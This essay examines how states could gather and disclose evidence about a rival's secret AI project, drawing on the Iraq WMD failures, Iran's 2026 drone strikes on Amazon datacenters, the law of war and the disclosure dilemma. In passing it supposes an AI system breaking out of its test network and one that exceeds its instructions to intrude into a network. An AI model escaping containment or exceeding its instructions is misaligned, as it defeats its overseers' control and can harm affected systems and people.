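The analysts all told the WMD Commission that political pressure had not changed any of their judgments. Their testimony deserves weight, though people may be reluctant to admit that they gave way to pressure, or may not have noticed that they did. The analyst who represented the Department of Energy denied any pressure but conceded that his department "didn't want to come out before the war" and contradict the claim that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear program. The department rejected Iraq's aluminum tubes as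 evidence for that claim but accepted the claim itself, partly because of reports that Iraq had sought uranium from Niger. A former senior intelligence officer said that this position had "made sense politically but not substantively".

The expectation of war could influence analysts without any order from above. Analysts told the commission that they had leaned towards worst-case assumptions because American troops might soon face whatever weapons Iraq had. Those assumptions were prudent for a general deciding whether to issue gas masks. But politicians also used the agencies' estimate to help decide whether to start the war, and nobody told its readers that it leaned towards the worst case. The agencies also wrote it in about three weeks, instead of the usual several months, after a senator requested it in September 2002.

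Pride and embarrassment delayed the correction of errors. Analysts in Iraq reported by the end of October 2003 that Curveball had made everything up, but the CIA did not withdraw his reports until May 2004. Some analysts blamed managers' worries about how withdrawing them would look, while the CIA's inspector general also cited the unfinished work in Iraq and disagreements among analysts. On the published evidence, politicians presented doubtful conclusions as certain but did not invent or dictate the intelligence, and people inside the agencies had reasons to avoid raising doubts.

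### What happened to later claims

The Iraq Inquiry found that many people believed the British government had overstated its case, and that this belief had damaged trust in official statements, particularly those based on intelligence that outsiders cannot check. A government that makes such a claim now has to overcome the distrust left by 2003 as well as any weakness in its evidence.

David Cameron faced public distrust left by the Iraq case in August 2013, when he asked Parliament to support military action against Syria in principle after a chemical attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people. He published a letter in which the chairman of the Joint Intelligence Committee, the body that had overseen the 2002 dossier, judged it "highly likely" that the Syrian government was responsible. Cameron avoided the earlier language of certainty and told MPs that they would have to make a judgment.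 He acknowledged that Iraq had "well and truly poisoned" public opinion.

Parliament rejected David Cameron's motion on Syria on 29 August 2013 by 285 votes to 272. Seven MPs could have reversed the result by changing sides, so even a small loss of trust after Iraq might have mattered. But the vote doesn't show how many MPs were thinking of Iraq. Some doubted that missile strikes would do any good, and others wanted to wait for the UN inspectors. In September the inspectors confirmed that someone had used the nerve agent sarin, but they had no mandate to say who.

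## What outsiders can learn about a secret AI project

If UN inspectors had found thousands of litres of anthrax in Iraq in early 2003, they would have proved a large part of the American and British case. Outsiders are unlikely to find such simple evidence about an AI program. Foreign officials could photograph the building, count the chips and talk to the engineers, and still disagree about whether the software was dangerous.

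Suppose State A suspects that State B is secretly building a dangerous AI system. State A needs to find out whether B has a large computing site, whether B uses it to develop AI, whether the resulting system is highly capable, and whether that system is dangerous, either because B means to attack with it or because B cannot control it. State A can answer yes to one of these questions and still know very little about the next. Analysts can easily mistake an answer to one for an answer to another, much as American analysts inferred what Iraq wanted its aluminium tubes for from what the tubes could do.

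The table gives a rough idea of how far each kind of evidence goes.

| Evidence | What A might learn from it | The most it can usually support |
|---|---|---|
| Chip purchases | How much computing power B could assemble | B could be developing AI |
| Power and cooling | Roughly how much hardware is running | B has a large computing site |
| Satellite images | Where the site is and how fast it is growing | B has a large computing site |
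| Staff movements | Which specialists work there | B uses the site to develop AI |
| Intercepts | What engineers and officials tell one another | The system is dangerous, if the right people discuss it |
| Insiders | Plans, test results and safety problems | The system is dangerous, if the insider is well placed and honest |

### Finding the site

Training a large AI system takes a lot of electricity. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, estimate that 5,000 Nvidia H100s, a type of chip widely used for AI, need about 6 megawatts. At that rate, 100,000 would need about 120 megawatts, as much as roughly 110,000 American homes use.

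A could be fairly confident of finding a single enormous site. Kahn (2026), in *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*, describes datacenters as sprawling complexes that depend on exposed cooling units, generators and gas turbines. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that the largest AI datacenters give off too much heat to be put underground easily. Satellite images taken over several months would also show how quickly B was expanding the site.

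Outsiders can find large datacenters much more easily than they can tell which one houses a secret AI project. A 2023 estimate cited by Scher and Thiergart put the number of datacenters above 10 MW at about 500 worldwide. In 2024, more than 80 percent of datacenter power went to work other than AI, though AI's share has probably grown since then. A large datacenter is therefore weak evidence of an AI project, and even weaker evidence of a dangerous one.

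Electricity use also becomes a poorer clue to a secret AI project over time. Scher and Thiergart cite estimates that the work AI chips do per watt grows about 1.6-fold each year, and that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given level of ability to about a third each year. If both trends hold, the power needed to reach that level falls by a factor of 1.6 × 3 = 4.8 a year. A system that takes 120 MW to train now would take 25 MW next year and about 5 MW the year after, for a training run of the same length.

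This calculation holds the level of ability fixed, but B could use the same improvements to train something better. Whoever has the most chips should still be able to build the most capable systems. Power consumption is therefore a decent clue to whether B is trying to take the lead, but a poor one to whether B can match the best system of two years ago. If that older system was dangerous enough to worry A, A will need to look for more than giant datacenters.

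Scher and Thiergart would put more effort into tracking chips than into searching for buildings. Fewer than 20 factories make advanced AI chips, so a government that could see their sales records could estimate how many B had bought. It would have to allow for smuggling and for any chips that B made itself. The total would give a rough upper limit on what B could build, but it would not show whether B was training a new model, running a chatbot for its citizens or storing the chips unused.

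### Working out what the site is for

Many AI chips can either train a new model or run an existing one, so A may know exactly where B's chips are without knowing what B is using them for. Scher and Thiergart think it would be difficult to use outside measurements, such as power consumption, to distinguish training a model from running one if a well-resourced state were trying to mislead the observers. Temporary access to the code would help, but B is unlikely to offer it to a government considering an attack.

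A may learn more by watching people. The researchers who matter to frontier AI probably number in the thousands or tens of thousands worldwide, according to Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*. A might notice if a few hundred of B's best-known specialists stopped publishing and moved to the same town. That would be good evidence of an AI project, but it would not show what they had achieved. If they had all joined a military institute, it would also suggest who was in charge. This clue may become less useful as AI systems take over more of the research, because they can do the work without anyone changing jobs or moving. Scher expects this shift within several years.

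Intercepted messages can reveal much more about a project's purpose. Scher's list of ways to look for covert research includes communications intelligence and financial intelligence about hiring and chip rentals. A might overhear B's engineers discussing a failed safety test, or a general asking for a system that could shut down A's power grid. But the speakers may be wrong or exaggerating. An engineer who wants a bigger budget has a reason to overstate what the model can do, and an official who repeats the claim to a minister may not understand it.

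Scher informally ranks whistleblowers first among ways to find covert projects. He suggests paying them, as the American financial regulator does. It gives informants 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects and has paid out over $2 billion since 2010. Asylum for a whistleblower's family might help too. A senior insider could answer all four of A's questions and might bring documents, since researchers usually keep records of their ideas and experiments.

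The obvious warning is Curveball, who also offered technical detail and wanted asylum. Generous rewards would attract people like him as well as honest informants. A could not rely on a polygraph to tell them apart, because scientists have not established that polygraphs are reliable for screening people. A would have to check whether the informant had worked where and when he said, and whether his documents were genuine. The Americans did not finish checks of this kind on Curveball until after they invaded Iraq.

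### Whether chips and buildings measure progress

Sabotage can deter a rival's AI project only if governments can tell when the project has become threatening. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold doubts that they can. He thinks the proposal for sabotage deterrence relies too heavily on watching computing power, chips and datacenters. Progress may depend just as much on new algorithms, model architectures and ways of learning more from the same data, and satellites can't photograph any of these.

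His main example is DeepSeek-R1, a model that a Chinese company released in January 2025. DeepSeek built it with much less money and infrastructure than American companies were using for their best models, which its developers attributed partly to better algorithms. Senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised. Anyone who had ranked AI developers by the size of their datacenters would have underrated DeepSeek.

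The research behind such savings can take very little computing power. Scher cites a 2025 study by Barnett, which found that researchers had developed around half of the algorithmic innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with the computing power of fewer than eight H100s. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a developer usually needs far more hardware to find out which ones are worth using. A project therefore becomes easier for A to notice as it gets closer to a finished frontier system.

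Arnold worries that the United States could overestimate or underestimate China's progress. It might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, conclude that China was surging ahead, and sabotage a harmless project. Or it might miss a new architecture and do nothing while China built superintelligence. He also thinks progress may come in bursts too fast for intelligence agencies to follow. They would have to watch many laboratories at once, including at least a dozen in the United States developing frontier models.

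In a reply the following month, Hendrycks and Khoja agreed that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs make conflict more likely, but blamed the race to superintelligence rather than their proposal for managing it. They argued that rivals would fear a surprise anyway, so it would be better for them to discuss red lines and arrange some transparency. They added that most projections have fully automated AI research taking months to years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to respond.

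This is a reasonable defence of the policy, but it does not help A prove its case. A can only show others what it has managed to see, whatever the cause of the poor visibility. Arnold's example is also limited, because DeepSeek released R1 openly and outsiders could test it. The example also involves underestimating a rival, and a government that makes this mistake is more likely to overlook a dangerous project than to bomb a harmless one. A can still use chips and buildings to estimate what B could do, but it would need evidence from inside the project to show what B has done.

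A would get the best evidence of what B's model can do by copying the model and testing it directly. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, think China could very likely steal a current American model if it wanted to. But as Arnold points out, spying on a rival's progress is hard to distinguish from stealing its secrets to win the race, and B would certainly call the copying theft.

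The stolen copy would also weaken the argument that B's sole possession of superintelligence is an imminent threat, because A would have it too. A could still argue that B might lose control of the system, but A would then have to explain why its own copy was safe.

### Disputes that full access does not settle

Wildeford and Delaney warn that a rival may be unable to judge an AI system's offensive abilities even if the developer works openly. In 2026, outside testers and OpenAI had trouble agreeing on a single measure of what OpenAI's models could do.

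METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimates a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model can complete half the time. In its June 2026 post on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, METR gave three values for the time horizon and did not consider them robust. If B's system had produced those results, A could have quoted the highest value and B the lowest without either making up a figure.

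*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports two very different scores for the same model on a test made up of interactive environments, all of which people can solve. On the day of Astra's release in September, the foundation reported a score of 62.7 percent with its standard harness, the software that connects a model to the test. Astra scored 99.9 percent with a different harness, which used OpenAI's own features for managing the information available to the model.

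The foundation treats the lower figure as the fair basis for comparing models from different companies. But A would want to know what B's system could do with the best software B had. A spy agency that stole the model without that software might badly underrate it. An agency might also intercept only the 99.9 percent figure and assume that the system would do as well at everything else.

OpenAI also took time to decide how dangerous Astra was, even though it had the model, the test records and the people who built it. On 7 August 2026, it said it "cannot rule out" that the unreleased model had reached the critical level of cyber capability, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*. More than three weeks later, on 1 September, *Path to Astra* named it the company's first model at the Critical level, which is above High in OpenAI's risk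 framework.

Suppose A had intercepted the August statement in a memo from B's laboratory. A careful developer has good reason to add safeguards against a danger it cannot rule out, so the memo alone would not show that the danger was more likely than not, which A would have to prove even on the balance of probabilities. The September statement would be much better evidence, but only of what the system could do. Two days after that statement, OpenAI began releasing Astra in a version that refuses advanced cyber requests. Whether such a system is dangerous depends partly on who can use it and what restrictions they face, and A would need separate evidence about both.

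Better testing would narrow these disputes, but the methods are immature. Scher and Thiergart think many important properties of AI systems may remain hard to verify even if inspectors are certain they are testing the right model.

The developer may also hold the evidence of harm that has already happened, even though such harm should be easier to prove. An intrusion into a portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, took place in June 2026, but OpenAI did not report it to Australia until September. A government that finds a break-in on its own network can examine the damage, but it may not be able to tell whether the intruder was a criminal, a foreign agency or an AI system that had exceeded its instructions. The developer's logs could be the only full record. If the developer works for B's government, A may never receive a report.

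### Iran's strikes on Amazon's datacenters

In March 2026 Iran attacked commercial datacenters that it said were helping its enemies' armed forces. The dispute that followed was simpler than A's would be, because nobody had to decide whether an AI system was dangerous. Iran only had to know what the buildings were being used for, but their use was still in doubt.

Before sunrise on 1 March, the day after the United States and Israel began their campaign against Iran, Iranian drones hit two datacenters in the United Arab Emirates belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business. Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* describes a devastating fire, power cuts and further damage as firefighters fought the fire. A nearby drone strike also damaged an AWS site in Bahrain. *Clouds of war* (2026), from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR),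 calls this the first documented case of a military operation deliberately targeting commercial datacenters.

At first even the cause was unclear to the public. AWS reported that "objects" had struck its infrastructure in the Emirates (The Stack). Late on 2 March, AWS confirmed that drones had "directly struck" two sites there (Fortune, 2026).

The attacks knocked out two of the three zones (clusters of one or more datacenters) in AWS's Emirati region, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*. Customers had trouble with banking, payments and delivery apps. In April, the disruption of a second zone in Bahrain made the whole region there unavailable, according to The Times of Israel's *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*. On 15 September, AWS announced that it could not restore its Bahrain network or one of the Emirati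 zones, according to The National's *Amazon Web Services unable to restore Bahrain data network* (2026).

The Fars news agency said that Iran had deliberately targeted the Bahrain site to identify its role in "supporting the enemy’s military and intelligence activities". That implied that the site had such a role but that Iran did not yet know what it was, and it is hard to see how attacking a datacenter would help Iran find out. Bahrain was also the only place where the damage seemed to be indirect, and Just Security could not tell whether the drone had narrowly missed the datacenter or been aimed at something else.

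The Intercept (2026) reported that on 11 March the Tasnim news agency listed dozens of other sites in the region as "Enemy Technology Infrastructure", including datacenters owned by Microsoft and Google. In July Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed to have destroyed Amazon infrastructure in Bahrain with cruise missiles. This time they said they were retaliating for American strikes on a nuclear power plant under construction in Iran. Nobody had independently verified the claim when AzerNEWS's *Iran says it struck Amazon data center infrastructure in Bahrain* reported it. Retaliation might explain why Iran wanted to hit the site, but it isn't evidence of what the site was used for.

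There was good public evidence that the American military used AWS, Amazon's cloud service, somewhere. Amazon is one of four companies in the Pentagon's $9 billion cloud contract. Kahn reported that the military ran Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, on AWS for some intelligence work. Several news organisations had reported that the military used Claude during the strikes on Iran. AWS declined to comment on Iran's claim.

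None of that showed that military work was done in the buildings Iran hit. Just Security found no public information that any of the armed forces involved had used them. It thought the United States was unlikely to have stored its most sensitive data there, because American rules generally require government data to stay in the United States or on military premises unless an official authorises otherwise. The buildings might more plausibly have helped to run AI systems, since distance slows the traffic between a model and its users, but Just Security made clear that this was speculation.

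Iran, too, very probably did not know whether American or Israeli forces were using the Emirati data centres it attacked. *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, from the British defence institute RUSI, considers it highly unlikely that Iran knew. It argues that Iran aimed at the sites deliberately, partly to frighten investors and put pressure on America's allies. Murphy, in *Why Iran targeted Amazon data centers*, suggests that they may have been targets of opportunity, since Iran launched thousands of missiles and drones at the Emirates and large, undefended buildings are easy to hit. On either account, Iran did not need proof of military use to decide on the attack.

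Commercial datacenters are especially hard to classify from outside. Cloud companies do not publish client lists or say where each client's work is running, and they can move that work between buildings and countries. RUSI concludes that armed forces cannot reliably determine whether an enemy is using a particular site, or how much. According to Lawfare, military and civilian customers may also share machines, separated only by software. A's evidence would have to be recent as well as accurate, because work that B's army was running in one datacenter on Monday might be in another city by Friday.

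### What the law of war says about doubt

Under the law of armed conflict, which regulates how states fight, an attacker may target an object only if it is a military objective. All other objects are civilian. A military objective must make "an effective contribution to military action", and destroying it must offer "a definite military advantage" in the circumstances at the time. Whether a datacenter qualifies will usually depend on its current or planned use.

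Just Security explains that a particular building must serve the military to qualify as a target, so a contract between Amazon and the Pentagon is not enough. A site that processes intelligence or runs targeting software would clearly qualify, but one that stores only the personnel files of park rangers would not, even if the rangers worked for an army agency. Nor would a site qualify merely because a military AI system used in the war had been trained there earlier, since the attacker has to show that the military is using the site now or plans to use it.

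The attacker also has to identify the target before firing, so an attack to find out whether a building is a military objective is unlawful. This is a serious problem for Iran's stated reason. Under the prevailing view, an attacker who is in doubt must treat the object as civilian. The US Defense Department's manual requires commanders to presume that an object is protected unless the information available at the time indicates that it is a military objective.

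This rule allows some doubt. Just Security lists several factors that affect how much is acceptable, including the value of the target, the attack's chance of success, and the harm to civilians if the attacker is wrong. A commander who is nearly sure about an isolated bunker may fire, but would need better information before destroying a datacenter that might store a hospital's records. An attack based on insufficient information can be indiscriminate, and therefore unlawful.

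Lawyers drew different conclusions from the same limited evidence. In *AWS in the Cross-Hairs*, Moffet and Travers call the Iranian attacks likely war crimes, because an attacker must determine what a building is used for and no public information supported Iran's claim. Just Security more cautiously says that the strikes were unlawful if the buildings were neither in military use nor almost certain to be, but leaves open whether they were in military use. This caution is fairer as long as secret evidence might exist. But Iran had a strong reason to publish such evidence and offered none, so its public justification remains very weak.

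On 5 March, American and Israeli forces bombed at least two datacenters in Tehran. Moffet and Travers did not have enough information to decide whether the strikes were lawful, though they thought such attacks risked being indiscriminate.

Even if an army uses a datacenter, the attacker still has to weigh the harm to civilians. Most lawyers agree that the whole building becomes a military objective, but they disagree about how to treat damage to the civilian servers inside. The United States and Israel do not count that damage separately when an attacker cannot hit one part of a building without the rest. The International Committee of the Red Cross says the attacker must count it and take feasible steps to reduce it.

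Both views require the attacker to consider foreseeable injuries elsewhere, such as harm to patients whose hospital loses its computer systems. Losing access to a banking app for a day does not count. The attacker therefore has to know something about the site's civilian customers as well as its military ones, and Just Security notes that this information is seldom readily available.

### Why a lawful target does not justify a war

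The rule on doubt applies once states are fighting. It binds the aggressor and the victim equally, so whether a state chooses its targets lawfully doesn't depend on whether it had the right to go to war. Just Security expressly leaves aside whether Iran had any right to attack the Emirates and Bahrain, a question that depends on the UN Charter.

Both sets of rules would apply to A's first strike, because a strike on B's territory would itself begin an armed conflict. A would need evidence that B was attacking or about to attack, and separate evidence that the building was a lawful target. If B's army used a datacenter to plan ordinary supply convoys, the building could be a lawful target in a war, but the convoys would give A no right to start one. If B were instead preparing an attack from a different datacenter, A could have a sound claim of self-defence and still bomb the wrong place.

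Doubt counts against A under both sets of rules. In wartime, A must presume that a building is civilian if its use is in doubt. When A pleads self-defence, it carries the burden of proof. But it is usually easier to prove that the building is a military target than to prove that A is entitled to act in self-defence. Just Security describes the threshold for an "effective contribution" to military action as relatively low. A might meet it with an intercept showing that B's air force runs targeting software at the site, even if the intercept contains nothing about an attack on A. A government that can prove only that the building is a military target will be tempted to publish that proof and let people assume that it justifies the war.

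A frontier AI project may not pass even the easier test. Suppose a private company in B is training a system for civilian customers, and A fears that B's army will eventually use it to design weapons. Future use can make a building a military objective, but Just Security's standard requires that use to be almost certain. A would need something like a signed order to transfer the system to the army and run it in the company's datacenter. A general belief that every government will want superintelligence for its armed forces would not be enough. If the company has finished training the system and moved it elsewhere, the old datacenter is not a lawful target merely because the system was trained there.

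## Showing evidence without exposing its sources

The best evidence about a secret AI project would come from inside it, perhaps from an engineer who talks, an intercepted order or a stolen copy of the model. State A can use such evidence privately when deciding whether to attack State B's datacenter. To persuade anyone else, it has to show some of the evidence, which B will also see.

### How publication destroys a source

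Suppose A announces that B's new system broke out of its test network in March. B's security service will start by asking who knew. Perhaps 2,000 people work on the project, but only 40 saw the test report. A month later, A answers sceptics by quoting a remark from a meeting that 12 people attended. If only three of them had also seen the report, B can narrow its search to three suspects.

B can also set a trap by giving each of the 40 a slightly different version of the next report. Six small changes of wording, each either made or left out, produce 2^6 = 64 versions, enough for all 40. If A then quotes the report, B can identify the informant from the wording. A can avoid this by paraphrasing, but a paraphrase is easier to dismiss.

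B's response depends on how A got the information. In a draft chapter of *Secrets in Global Governance*, the political scientists Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson explain that a state that learns of an intercept can change its communication channels, and one that sees its own site in a satellite photograph can move or hide it. An exposed informant may face expulsion, prison or death. B doesn't have to be sure who talked. It can replace its encryption and transfer all three suspects, and A will hear nothing more from inside the project. If the system was a year from completion, A will have no more warnings during the year when it most needs them.

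Revealing evidence sometimes prompts the target to destroy it. After Germany released drone photographs during the investigation of war crimes in the former Yugoslavia, Serbian leaders returned to the mass graves and scattered what was in them, according to a source quoted in *Secrets in Global Governance* (Carnegie and Carson 2020).

Some disclosures do very little damage to intelligence collection, because the target already knows about the method, would soon learn of it anyway, or can't do much in response. B surely assumes that satellites photograph its datacenters, and it can't move a 120-megawatt site overnight, so A could publish those pictures right away. Revealing evidence of what B means to do with the site would do much more damage.

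### Research on the disclosure dilemma

Carnegie and Carson call this problem a disclosure dilemma. A state faces one only if it would gain from showing that another state broke the rules but would also suffer when others adapted to what it revealed.

Carnegie and Carson think a government usually fails to convince others when it publishes its conclusion but removes the details that point to the source, which intelligence officers call scrubbing. Other governments can't follow up a claim without details, and they know the accuser has a stake in the outcome, so they have good reason to suspect manipulation.

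Scrubbing evidence to protect its sources can make it much less persuasive, as an example with invented numbers illustrates. Suppose neutral governments think there is a 10 percent chance that B's project is dangerous. They expect A to claim secret proof in 95 percent of cases where a rival's project is dangerous, but also in 60 percent of cases where it is harmless, because A may be mistaken or lying. The bare claim multiplies the odds of danger by 0.95/0.60, or about 1.6, and raises the probability to 15 percent. Suppose A instead shows them B's plan for using the system against A's power grid. If they would expect A to produce a genuine-looking plan in 50 percent of dangerous cases and 2 percent of harmless ones, the odds rise 25-fold and the probability reaches about 74 percent.

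Carnegie and Carson's nuclear cases include Pakistan in 1978, when the United States had clear signs that Pakistan had misled it about a secret weapons program. American officials recognised that making the information public would help other countries stop or punish Pakistan, but they kept it to themselves. By January 1979, according to the National Security Archive's *The United States and Pakistan's Quest for the Bomb*, American intelligence thought that Pakistan "may soon acquire all the essential components" of a gas centrifuge plant.

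An international organisation can ease the dilemma if states trust it with secrets. It checks their raw intelligence and publishes a conclusion without the sensitive details. *The Disclosure Dilemma* (Carnegie and Carson, 2019) tests this idea using new data on the intelligence that states gave to the IAEA and an analysis of every known case of nuclear proliferation. It finds that when the agency became better at protecting intelligence, states shared more of it and the number of suspected nuclear facilities fell.

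The increase in sharing is unsurprising, and it fits what happened at the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. American officials had resisted giving the tribunal classified evidence, but they shared important intelligence once it had better procedures for protecting secrets. This helped prosecutors indict Slobodan Milošević, the Yugoslav president. The fall in suspected facilities is harder to credit to confidentiality, because the IAEA was changing in other ways. After the Gulf War exposed Iraq's hidden nuclear program, the agency put more effort into finding clandestine work and less into routine inspections of declared sites (Carnegie Endowment, 2012). That shift, like better confidentiality, could have discouraged secret construction.

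The arrangement also gives the best-informed states quiet influence, since they can report their rivals and say nothing about their friends. Shared intelligence can also leak, and an official at one organisation told Carnegie and Carson that its members expected a few states to have hacked some of its systems. Despite the risks to both the agencies and the inspectors, Acton (2014), in *International Verification and Intelligence*, considers intelligence sharing critical to verifying arms control agreements.

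Governments also stay silent for reasons other than protecting sources. In *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare* (2018), Carnegie and Carson model a powerful state that discovers a violation and must decide whether to tell other states. Telling them helps if they can force the violator to stop. If they can't, the news may persuade other countries that cheating is common, or frighten the violator's neighbours into arming themselves. Declassified American documents fit the model. They show that officials hid foreign nuclear progress when they thought they could not reverse it and that other countries would follow. A government's silence about a rival's program is therefore poor evidence that the government knows nothing about it.

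### Five disclosures compared

Governments have tried several ways of showing secret evidence, with mixed results. Votes and alliances only imperfectly show whether the evidence persuaded anyone.

| Case | What the accuser showed | What it cost | Whether it persuaded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet missiles in Cuba, 1962 | Aerial photographs | The CIA reported damage to its collection | Yes, quickly |
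| Libya, 1986 | The content and dates of intercepted messages | Libya reportedly changed its codes | Some allies; most UN members condemned the strike |
| Al-Shifa factory, Sudan, 1998 | A description of one soil sample | Probably little | Few outsiders |
| Syria's reactor, 2008 | Photographs from inside the building | Unknown, but the reactor was already gone | Largely, about the reactor; less about a weapons program |
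| Russia's plans for Ukraine, 2021–22 | Troop numbers, satellite images and descriptions of plots | No confirmed loss | Partly, until the invasion |

In October 1962 Adlai Stevenson, the American ambassador to the UN, showed the Security Council large photographs of Soviet missile sites in Cuba. The audience had some reason to distrust him, because eighteen months earlier he had unknowingly shown the UN a misleading photograph of a plane the CIA had painted in Cuban colours. But the new pictures were detailed, and within days the Soviet Union confirmed that the missiles existed by agreeing to withdraw them.

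The Soviet Union had shot down an American U-2 spy plane in 1960, so the aircraft was hardly a secret. The disclosures still did harm. A CIA memo of March 1963, which Carnegie and Carson quote, complained that American intelligence had revealed so much about its work, from collection to analysis, that "the Soviets will know exactly what mistakes to avoid in the future". Another memo that month, from the agency's director, said that the disclosures had impaired its ability to collect intelligence. (The United States did not rest its naval blockade on Article 51, and photographs of missiles would not by themselves have proved that an attack was coming.)

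The evidence against Libya was less visible. After a bomb killed two American soldiers and a Turkish woman in a West Berlin discotheque in April 1986, President Reagan ordered air strikes on Libya and gave a speech calling the evidence "irrefutable". He described messages from Tripoli ordering an attack on Americans, and later messages from Libyan diplomats in East Berlin reporting its success. Anyone in Tripoli who heard the speech could work out that the Americans were reading Libya's diplomatic messages.

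Reagan did not release the transcripts, so other governments still had to take his word. Britain let American aircraft use its bases, while France refused to let them cross its airspace. In November the UN General Assembly condemned the strikes by 79 votes to 28, with 33 abstentions. Some of the 79 may have believed Reagan about the bombing but thought the strikes unlawful. In 2001 a Berlin court convicted four people of the bombing and found that Libya's secret service had been involved, so the central accusation held up. But the court had witnesses and East German files that nobody could have shown the UN in 1986.

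In August 1998 American missiles destroyed the Al-Shifa pharmaceutical factory in Khartoum, two weeks after al-Qaeda bombed two American embassies in East Africa. Officials said that a soil sample from near the factory contained EMPTA, a chemical used to make VX nerve agent. They would not release the sample or say who had taken it. Some at first claimed that the factory made no medicines, though it made a large share of Sudan's. Sudan asked for a UN investigation, but the United States saw no need for one. In 1999 the American government unfroze the factory owner's bank accounts after he sued, but did not admit a mistake.

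The secrecy is harder to defend here than in the Libyan case. A second laboratory could have tested part of the sample without learning the collector's name. That would have shown whether the sample contained the chemical, though not where the soil came from.

Israel bombed a building in the Syrian desert in September 2007, and neither it nor the United States said why. The following April, American officials showed Congress and reporters photographs from inside the building and compared them with a North Korean reactor. They said they had waited because publicity might have pushed Syria to retaliate. By then Syria had cleared the site. Mohamed ElBaradei, who headed the IAEA, complained that the agency had received the information so late. His inspectors still found uranium particles there in June 2008, and in 2011 the IAEA concluded that the building was very likely a reactor.

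The officials said they had high confidence that the building in the pictures was a reactor but low confidence that it belonged to a weapons program, partly because they had not found a plant for extracting plutonium. So even a successful disclosure answered only one of the questions that matter in a claim of self-defence.

The most ambitious disclosures came before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. From late 2021, the United States and Britain published estimates of Russian troop numbers and warned of specific plots. In early February 2022, American officials said that Russia planned to use corpses in a film of a fake Ukrainian attack. When a reporter asked for evidence, a State Department spokesman replied that the declassified information he had just read out was the evidence.

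Commercial satellite pictures showed the Russian army near the border, so anyone could check that part of the warning that Russia would invade Ukraine, but not the part about Vladimir Putin's intentions. French intelligence thought an invasion would be too damaging for Russia, and Ukraine's president complained that the warnings were causing panic. Russia then invaded on 24 February 2022, which proved the main claim true. If A strikes first and succeeds, it will prevent the event that could have proved its own warning true.

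The photographs of Cuba and Syria did better than the descriptions of messages and soil, probably because other people could examine them and later compare them with what was on the ground. But showing raw intelligence doesn't guarantee accuracy. Powell played recordings of intercepted Iraqi conversations to the Security Council in 2003 and was still wrong about the weapons.

### When secrecy protects weak evidence

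Governments that withhold evidence usually say they are protecting sources and methods. That may be true, but a government relying on one unreliable informant has a strong incentive to say the same thing. During a trade dispute with the European Union over shipbuilding, South Korea refused to reveal its companies' costs, saying that competitors could use the figures. Carnegie and Carson note that outsiders could not tell whether the figures were sensitive or would have shown that South Korea had broken the rules.

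Suppose outsiders think A's evidence is equally likely to be strong or weak. If governments with strong evidence withhold it half the time, and governments with weak evidence withhold it 95 percent of the time, then A's refusal to show its evidence should lower outsiders' estimate of the chance that it is strong from 50 to about 34 percent (0.50 out of 1.45). If good sources are so fragile that even governments with strong evidence withhold it 90 percent of the time, the estimate falls only to about 49 percent. Outsiders can therefore infer less from a refusal when there are better reasons for secrecy, which makes a weak case easier to hide.

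Secrecy also keeps evidence from experts who could correct it. In 2002, it kept British specialists from seeing the report their superiors used to answer their doubts about Iraq. Publication would have exposed some of the mistakes sooner. For example, a retired rocket engineer could have commented on the dimensions of the aluminium tubes.

A government still need not publish everything. Disclosure may put an informant's life at risk, and newspaper readers can't judge an informant's honesty much better than analysts can. But A should have to explain what harm a particular disclosure would do. Protecting "sources and methods" is a good reason to hide an engineer's name, but not to hide a photograph from a satellite that everyone knows about.

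### Whether the law requires publication

Article 51 leaves open what evidence a state must give the Security Council. Governments have argued more openly about whether to publish evidence when one state blames another for a cyberattack. As Attorney General, Wright (2018) gave the British position in *Cyber and International Law in the 21st Century*, saying there is "no legal obligation requiring a state to publicly disclose the underlying information" behind an attribution. A state that responds must still be confident it has identified the culprit. Britain might name the culprit in public, in private or not at all, depending on its interests.

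The emphasis was different in the UN's *Group of Governmental Experts on Developments in the Field of Information* (2015), which experts from countries including the United States, Britain, Russia and China had agreed three years before the speech. It said accusations that states had committed wrongful acts "should be substantiated", and another UN expert group repeated this in 2021. "Should" sounds like a recommendation, and the experts did not say how much evidence would be enough or who had to see it. Wright praised the group's work in his speech but plainly did not think it had created a duty to publish evidence.

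The American law professor Eichensehr (2020), in *The Law and Politics of Cyberattack Attribution*, argues that international law should require a state that publicly accuses another of a cyberattack to give enough evidence for others to cross-check or corroborate the accusation. A victim could still choose to say nothing. Companies and researchers could compare the evidence with what they had seen themselves, and governments would have a clearer record of what states do in cyberspace.

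She criticises the United States, Britain, France and the Netherlands for trying to stop such a rule from developing. These governments often publish some evidence but call doing so a policy choice, which keeps anyone from citing the practice as proof of a duty under customary law.

Governments have published widely varying amounts of evidence when attributing cyberattacks, according to Eichensehr. After hackers attacked Sony Pictures in 2014, the FBI blamed North Korea in a press release with very few details, and several security experts said they did not believe it. The FBI then added that the hackers had slipped up and revealed internet addresses that only North Korea used. In October 2018, the Dutch could present much more evidence against Russian military intelligence because its officers had been physically present in the Netherlands. Banks (2017) writes in *State Responsibility and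 Attribution of Cyber Intrusions After Tallinn 2.0* that a December 2016 report by American agencies on Russian hacking included malware samples but little forensic evidence that Russia was responsible.

The FBI's second attempt supports both sides of the argument over disclosing evidence. Outsiders could use the addresses it released, but releasing them also showed North Korea's hackers which mistake to avoid next time. A strict disclosure rule might lead some victims to say nothing when revealing good evidence could compromise its source.

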